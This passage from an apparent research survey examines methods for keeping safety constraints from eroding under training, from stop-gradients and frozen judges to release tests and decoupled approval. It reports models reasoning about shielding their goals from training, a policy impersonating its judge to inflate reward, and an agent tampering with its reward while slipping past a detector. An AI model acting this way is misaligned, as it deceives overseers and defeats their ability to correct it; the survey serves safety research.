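A gradient step changes weights that many behaviours share, so learning to repair programs also changed how Batjargal and Tomuro's model wrote them. A written revision leaves the weights alone but affects every later task in which the agent reads it, so one bad note can do a lot of damage at once. This difference would explain why safety declined gradually in Absolute-Zero and suddenly in the refund simulation, though a few runs can't establish a general pattern. A written revision is also easier to undo, because deleting it restores the old agent exactly.

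Neither study measures how much gradient training adds to the effect of selection. Measuring this would require one agent to improve on the same tasks in two ways, once by training its weights and once by editing its notes, with the same safety test after each.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model's own reasoning could also influence how training changes it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape later models. The evaluators, at Apollo Research, had not prompted it to do so. OpenAI has published similar examples from training an internal model.

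*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes a related episode. During training, the model considered which answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training.

A model's choice of actions can weaken or preserve a safety constraint by changing the behaviour available for training to reinforce, even if the optimiser does not favour a looser rule. In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which could preserve a safety constraint. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

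### What a lower safety score can mean

Before-and-after tests can show that an agent's safety score fell, but not whether the cause was forgetting, a change in the agent's situation, or pressure against the constraint.

Forgetting seems the most likely explanation for the Absolute-Zero result. Its coding problems gave the model no practice in refusing harmful requests, so training could overwrite that behaviour without rewarding harm. If the model sometimes refused ordinary problems, those refusals earned no reward, so training may also have made it more compliant in general.

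SE-Agent's weights stayed fixed, so a loss of earlier training cannot explain the drop in refusals. But the prompt included coding strategies in the second test and not in the first. Any long passage of coding advice might have lowered refusals, whether or not the agent had selected it for success. Testing the original agent with an equally long passage of ordinary coding advice would check this.

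The refund simulation is the clearest case of pressure, because breaking the rule earned a better rating. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that repeated feedback strengthens an agent's focus on goals and on pleasing users until it neglects safety. They also suggest shallow safety training and too much trust in unchecked information as possible causes.

OpenAI notes that a model can recognise a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Its score would then fall even if its behaviour in real use had not changed.

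To test whether pressure to succeed makes agents less safe, researchers could run the same self-improvement process on two matched sets of tasks, with an unsafe shortcut raising the success rate in only one set. If safety fell equally in both, this pressure would not be the main cause. For agents that train their weights, another run with random rewards would show how much safety they lose from the updates alone.

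Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It might show whether reward was making refusals less common in a system like Absolute-Zero. Agents that rewrite their own notes would need a different method, because their revisions happen outside reinforcement learning.

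## Tests of ways to separate the constraint from the policy

A before-and-after test can show that a constraint has weakened only after it has happened, so designers also try to prevent the weakening by separating the constraint from the policy. They can block gradients between the two, update them at different speeds, fix the rule before training starts, or change which actions a judge rates. These measures address different failures, so one that stops training from loosening the rule may do nothing about an understated cost or a weak penalty.

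### Gradients and weights

The simplest way to separate the constraint from the policy is a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat the cost estimate as a constant in the policy's loss. If the policy needs a derivative that passes through the critic, a separate optimiser for the policy's weights also keeps the policy's loss from changing the critic.

Both measures prevent training from increasing the Lagrangian directly by raising the budget or lowering the estimated cost. This doesn't need an experiment to confirm, because weights that are never updated cannot change.

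Neither measure protects an evaluator that shares layers with the policy. Suppose the evaluator and the policy both use a feature f, and the evaluator estimates cost as wf. Even if w stays fixed, policy training can move f from 1 to 0.5, which halves the estimated cost. Separate networks prevent this too, but they require storing a second model.

Separating the evaluator from the policy does not correct the evaluator's existing errors. Suppose a policy gives safe answers 90% of the time, harmful answers that the evaluator detects 9.9% of the time, and harmful answers that it classifies as safe 0.1% of the time, so the evaluator detects 99% of harmful answers. As in the two-action example, a harmful answer earns 2 more reward than a safe one. Undetected harmful answers have no estimated cost, so no multiplier can discourage them. If each update multiplies the odds of an undetected harmful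 answer against a safe one by e^0.2, or about 1.22, the two are about equally common after 34 updates. By then the evaluator misses nearly all harmful answers, although its weights have not changed.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing separate weights. Their agent collected apples in simulated 3D rooms. The distance between two movable blocks stored its reward, so the agent could raise its reward by pushing them. They trained a separate network to detect this tampering, subtracted the network's predicted probability of tampering from the reward, and ended the run when that probability passed 0.5.

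The detector caught every run with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it tampered in 84% of runs, compared with 78% for an agent with no detector. Tampering rates for agents of this kind varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs, so the detector probably did not make tampering worse, but it clearly did not help. In 46% of runs, the agent trained against the detector tampered without triggering it. It had learned to turn from one block to the other and move each a little at a time.

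In *DeepInnovator* (2026), a method for training a research agent, one model comments on a draft and another alone decides whether the revision is better. The paper argues that the agent cannot earn reward by echoing the comments, because the commenting model has no part in the reward. This reasoning is sound but limited, because the deciding model is still a learned evaluator, and any keywords or padding that fool it will still earn reward.

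### A slower multiplier

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), an early method for constrained deep reinforcement learning, separates the constraint from the policy by updating them at different speeds. It updates the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the constraint's multiplier λ slowest. Its proof requires the step sizes to shrink, but not so fast that training stalls, and the multiplier's step to become negligible relative to the policy's. Steps of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, where k counts updates, meet these conditions. After 100 updates the multiplier's step is 16% of the policy's, and after 10,000 it is 2.5%.

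The penalty is then almost constant while the policy adapts to it, and each change in λ is based on a policy that has nearly finished adapting. Training converges to a fixed point under some further conditions on stability and noise. The final policy satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the cost that guides training also satisfies it. A local minimum is a policy whose cost no small change can reduce.

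This separation addresses only the weak penalty, since the designer writes the budget and the cost function beforehand. The policy learns from a critic that predicts reward minus penalty, but Tessler and colleagues update the multiplier from the constraint as measured in sampled runs, which protects it from a bad critic.

Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings in cost with a faster multiplier, which partly contradicts the two-timescale theory. That theory assumes the policy settles near a best response that changes smoothly with λ. In the two-action example, the best response jumps as λ passes 2, so slowing the multiplier cannot remove the swings.

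Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Three ended within the limit, at 15.2%, 24% and 24.3%. The other three ended slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

### Frozen judges

Safe RLHF separates the constraint from the policy more strictly in time, by freezing the evaluator for a whole round of training. The policy cannot change the rule or the estimate during a round, but it can still find the estimate's errors, as happened with the frozen reward model in *Cooper*.

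In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked a frozen judge's accuracy while a policy trained against it. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy was a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The policy solved competition-style mathematics problems, and its reward was the share of eight votes in which the judge accepted its answer. The researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

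They scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 5% of the wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.88. If the policy learns to make wrong answers so persuasive that the judge accepts 60% of them, the coefficient falls to 0.44. The average reward rises from 0.68 to about 0.85, though the policy solves no more problems.

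Kenton and colleagues observed this pattern. As the policy trained, its reward kept rising, the judge's coefficient fell steadily, and the share of correct answers peaked and then declined. The judge's weights never changed, so the whole decline came from changes in the answers. The policy had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

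In the debate version, the same policy model also acted as a critic that argued the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer than without the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key.

This worked only if the critic kept learning. In preliminary experiments, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Joint training can therefore protect a frozen judge, provided the critic gains when the policy fails. Changing the judge's task to comparing two solutions at once did not help, because the policy learned to exploit the judge faster.

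Some of the judge's longer stability may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and spent only about half of each batch on solutions. Slower training would not easily explain the higher peak. A more serious concern is that the critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training without such limits probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. They also expect that judges may find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on questions with no definite right answer, which include many questions about harm.

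### Budgets and penalties fixed in advance

A designer can also take decisions about the rule out of training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) fix both the budget d and the penalty weight λ, and train a language model to maximise

J_R − λ max(J_C − d, 0)

The penalty applies only above the budget, which makes a fixed λ far more useful than in the ordinary Lagrangian. In the two-action example, the ordinary Lagrangian with λ = 3 pushes the policy to p = 0, because less risk always raises the score. With the new formula, the policy stops at p = 0.1, because more risk raises the score below the budget and lowers it above the budget. Any λ above 2 gives the same result.

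The best policy under this formula can exceed the budget by at most the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, divided by λ. This is because it scores at least as well as the best policy within the budget, so its penalty cannot exceed the extra reward it earns, which cannot exceed that gap. Pandit and colleagues state that the excess is at most ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max limits the size of the reward. That holds for rewards between 0 and R_max, but if rewards can be as low as −R_max, the gap and the required λ are twice as large.

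The theorem assumes that training finds the optimum. In practice, the experiments use a moderate λ without calculating R_max, and the ablations suggest that this is enough to keep safety high. Like a relaxation cost, though, a fixed penalty stops working if the rewards grow too large.

Experiments by Tessler and colleagues show how hard it is to choose one penalty for several tasks. They used a simpler penalty on all torque, including torque within the limit. A weight of 0.1 kept four of the six robots under the limit, but one of the four, HalfCheetah, earned a reward of about zero, compared with 1,547 with the learned multiplier. The simulated humanoid stayed above the limit even at a weight of 100.

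Fixing the penalty also leaves the cost model's errors in place. Pandit and colleagues address these errors by training their cost model on safe and unsafe labels alone. Safe RLHF also trains its cost model on rankings, and they argue that rankings can outweigh the labels, because five responses supply ten comparisons but only five labels. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. Their cost model agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and human evaluators preferred the resulting policy in about 60% of comparisons. The cost model's disagreements with humans in the other 8% of cases are fixed errors of the kind that a policy can learn to exploit.

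*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which the true objective is known. A robot on a grid of 25 squares can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor gives the same reading for covered and clean squares. When trained on that reading, the robot covered two of the four units of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a fixed penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end. The robot trained with this penalty covered none, delivered two units, and ended the run still carrying a third.

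Osei says the dirt went undelivered because the route was not yet efficient. Discounting may also have weakened the penalty. Each step of delay reduced its weight by 5%, so a penalty of 2 that came 14 steps later counted for 0.98, less than the immediate reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. The new robot also trained for longer than the first and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the first robot.

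Osei proves that in this world apparent progress always equals true deliveries plus the cost. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that true deliveries fall short of apparent progress by at most K. No experiment trains a policy under such a cap, and the proof holds only if the cost covers every way of fooling the sensor.

A compromise is to learn the multiplier once and then fix it. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) freeze the language model, the reward model and the cost model. They generate several responses to each prompt in a small sample and search for the λ at which average cost would meet the budget. The search is simple because a higher λ never raises that average. At deployment, the model can generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

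Suppose a frozen model takes the risky action half the time, and that action has 2 more reward and 1 more cost than the alternative. The method multiplies each action's probability by e raised to its reward minus λ times its cost. The odds of the risky action are then e^(2 − λ), so λ must be about 4.2 to reduce its probability to 0.1. Because the policy is frozen, there is no feedback to cause oscillation. Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be wrong if deployment prompts differ from the sample, and any mistake in the cost model carries over to the method.

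*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software whose self-improvement loop can tighten its own limits but never loosen them. A program checks every state of a simplified model of the system to confirm that no action can bypass the safety check. The one-way rule prevents loosened limits within that model, but it also makes any limit that is too strict permanent unless someone outside the loop changes it.

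### Safety tests on held-out data

A test before release leaves training alone and decides only whether anyone gets to use the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents such a method, HC-RLHF. It splits the prompts into two sets and trains on the first under a deliberately strict version of the constraint. It then scores the policy's responses to the second set and calculates

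upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the permitted chance of error. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no policy.

Suppose the costs average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 0 and the permitted chance of error is 10%. With 4,000 responses, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.04, so the policy passes. With 1,000, the bound is 0.02 and the same policy fails, because the smaller sample leaves too much uncertainty about the average.

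The paper proves that the method's chance of returning a policy over the limit is no higher than the maximum the designer sets, assuming that average costs are normally distributed and that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method returned no unsafe policies in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time.

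However, the test measures safety with the same cost model that guided training. It therefore catches a weak penalty, but if the cost model misses one kind of harm, a policy that often produces that harm can pass with high confidence. The paper's independent evidence is encouraging but limited. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46, more harmful on 29 and equally harmful on 25.

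Human labels in the final test would close this gap, at least for harm that people can recognise. If labellers check 300 random responses and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below 1%.

The tampering detector shows why an evaluator can be more useful outside training than inside it. It caught every run with tampering when the agent had not trained against it, but failed badly when used as a training penalty. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system.

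Reusing a release test gradually turns it back into a training signal. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten of them has a 65% chance that at least one passes, assuming independent results. Reducing the chance to 1% per candidate lowers the total to about 10%, but only if the candidates do not depend on earlier results. In practice, a developer revises the policy after each failure. Each revision can then use some information about the test prompts, so later candidates may fit those prompts better without becoming safer in general.

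*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with this problem in agents that revise themselves and keep the revisions that pass a benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals whether a revision passed but not its score, and spreads the permitted error over every possible history of decisions. Ten pass-or-fail rounds allow for 1,023 different tests, counting each round once for every history that could precede it. Dividing a 10% error equally among them would leave about 0.01% for each test. Each test would then need about eight times as many prompts as a single test allowed the full 10% to keep the same margin between the average and the upper bound.

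*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that REUSE reduced the share of wrongly accepted revisions from as much as 20.7% under existing methods to zero. It also notes that reusing the ImageNet image benchmark and Kaggle competition data has caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. This is reassuring for people who consult a test occasionally, but an automated search that consults it thousands of times could come closer to the worst case.

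### Decoupled approval

All these measures assume that the policy cannot interfere with the measurement. That assumption failed with the movable blocks, and Uesato and colleagues mainly propose a way to learn from feedback that the agent can corrupt.

Decoupled approval trains the agent on approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is given its long-term consequences. The agent maximises the rating of each step separately, so it gains nothing by preparing a chance to tamper later. It could still gain from an action that tampers immediately, because an ordinary agent carries out an action before receiving its rating. To prevent this, decoupled approval samples two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out the first, the supervisor rates the second, and only the rated action becomes more or less likely.

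Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. With ordinary approval, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose the policy tampers 20% of the time, and the action it takes is chosen independently of the action being rated. Tampering then raises the average rating of both actions by 2. Working averages 3 and tampering averages 2, so training favours working.

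In general, let A(k) be the true rating of the queried action k, and b the amount that the executed action adds. The expected update is

E[(A(k) + b) ∇ log π(k)] = E[A(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[b] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, which leaves the update that honest ratings would have produced.

The proof requires tampering to shift all ratings equally. In the example, if tampering added 10 only to its own ratings, it would average 2 and working would average 1. Working would still have the higher average if the tampering rate were below 10%. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method can tolerate such actions while they are rare, but they have not proved it.

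The table shows their results on a task where the agent collects small apples, then unlocks a door to reach a large one.

| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
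| Reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching to approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling then removed at least half of the remaining tampering. The 6% in the last row comes from an agent with no reason to tamper, so the best decoupled agent probably disturbed the blocks only by accident. Each figure is the average of two training runs.

The supervisor in this experiment was a network trained on the true rewards that could rate actions over about 100 million steps. Human ratings would be scarcer and less accurate, and people would have to judge actions whose results they never see. Decoupling stops the policy from corrupting the ratings, but it does not correct a supervisor who approves harmful actions.

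How the supervisor forms a rating matters too. *MONA* (2025), a later method that also trains on approval one step at a time, discusses a range of options. A supervisor can rate an action by predicting how useful it will be, without observing the outcome. A supervisor who waits for the outcome may reward a hidden trick because it appeared to work. At the extreme, a supervisor who plays out the whole run and uses the final reward as the rating has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

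### Shields and recovery policies

A shield filters the policy's actions directly, so it needs no multiplier or penalty that could lag behind the policy. If the designer knows the rule and how the environment behaves, the shield can use both to check actions. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) wanted a method for robots that learn from camera images, where designers often lack this knowledge.

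One method trains a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores the constraint, and a recovery policy, which minimises the risk predicted by a safety critic. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and if the predicted risk is above a fixed threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy's training data then pair its own proposal with the outcome of the recovery action, so it learns that dangerous proposals bring it no benefit. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

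The critic first learns from stored examples of violations, such as a simulated robot steered into the nearest obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. Most of the other methods used the same critic with the same initial training, so the advantage came from handing over control instead of adding a penalty.

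In a test on one task, leaving out the critic's initial training did far more damage than leaving out its later updates. So a critic that stopped learning before the policy started was almost as useful on that task as one that kept learning alongside the policy.

The table gives the share of the remaining violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control. In the rest, the critic had rated the proposed action as safe enough, which shows how much a learned shield depends on its critic. The two columns are for a recovery policy that learned its actions directly and one that planned them with a learned model of the environment.

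| Task | Direct | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0% | not tested |

In the first two tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it or took over too late. On the surgical robot, every violation happened when the critic had not triggered the recovery policy, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them.

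Reward can make these errors more important. In the block-lifting tasks, the task policy lost a point at every step until it succeeded, and a violation ended the run, so toppling a block could spare it further penalties. The shield prevents this wherever the critic recognises the danger. The dangerous actions that can still increase reward are those whose risk the critic underestimates, and training on reward alone pushes the task policy towards them.

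### Which separation blocks which failure

The table shows what kind of support each entry has. "Argument" means the entry follows from how the method works, but none of the experiments above tested it.

| Separation | Loosened rule | Understated cost | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient or separate optimiser | Blocks direct gradients (argument) | Blocks direct gradients but not changes through shared layers (argument) | No effect |
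| Separate networks | Blocks changes through shared weights (argument) | Leaves existing errors open to exploitation (experiment) | No effect |
| Slow multiplier | No effect | No effect | Converges under strict conditions (theorem), with small excesses on three of six robots (experiment) |
| Frozen judge | Blocks it during each round (argument) | Leaves existing errors open to exploitation (experiment) | No effect |
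| Frozen judge with debate | Blocks it during each round (argument) | Delays exploitation (experiment) | No effect |
| Fixed budget and penalty | Blocks it (argument) | Leaves it open (argument) | Limits the excess if the penalty is large enough (theorem) |
| Held-out safety test | Detects it if the test keeps the original limit (argument) | Detects it only with outside labels (argument) | Detects it (theorem and experiment) |
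| Decoupled approval | No effect | Blocks tampering that shifts all ratings equally (theorem and experiment), but not the supervisor's mistakes (argument) | No effect |
| Learned shield with recovery policy | No effect | Inherits the critic's errors (experiment) | Replaces the penalty with direct control (experiment) |
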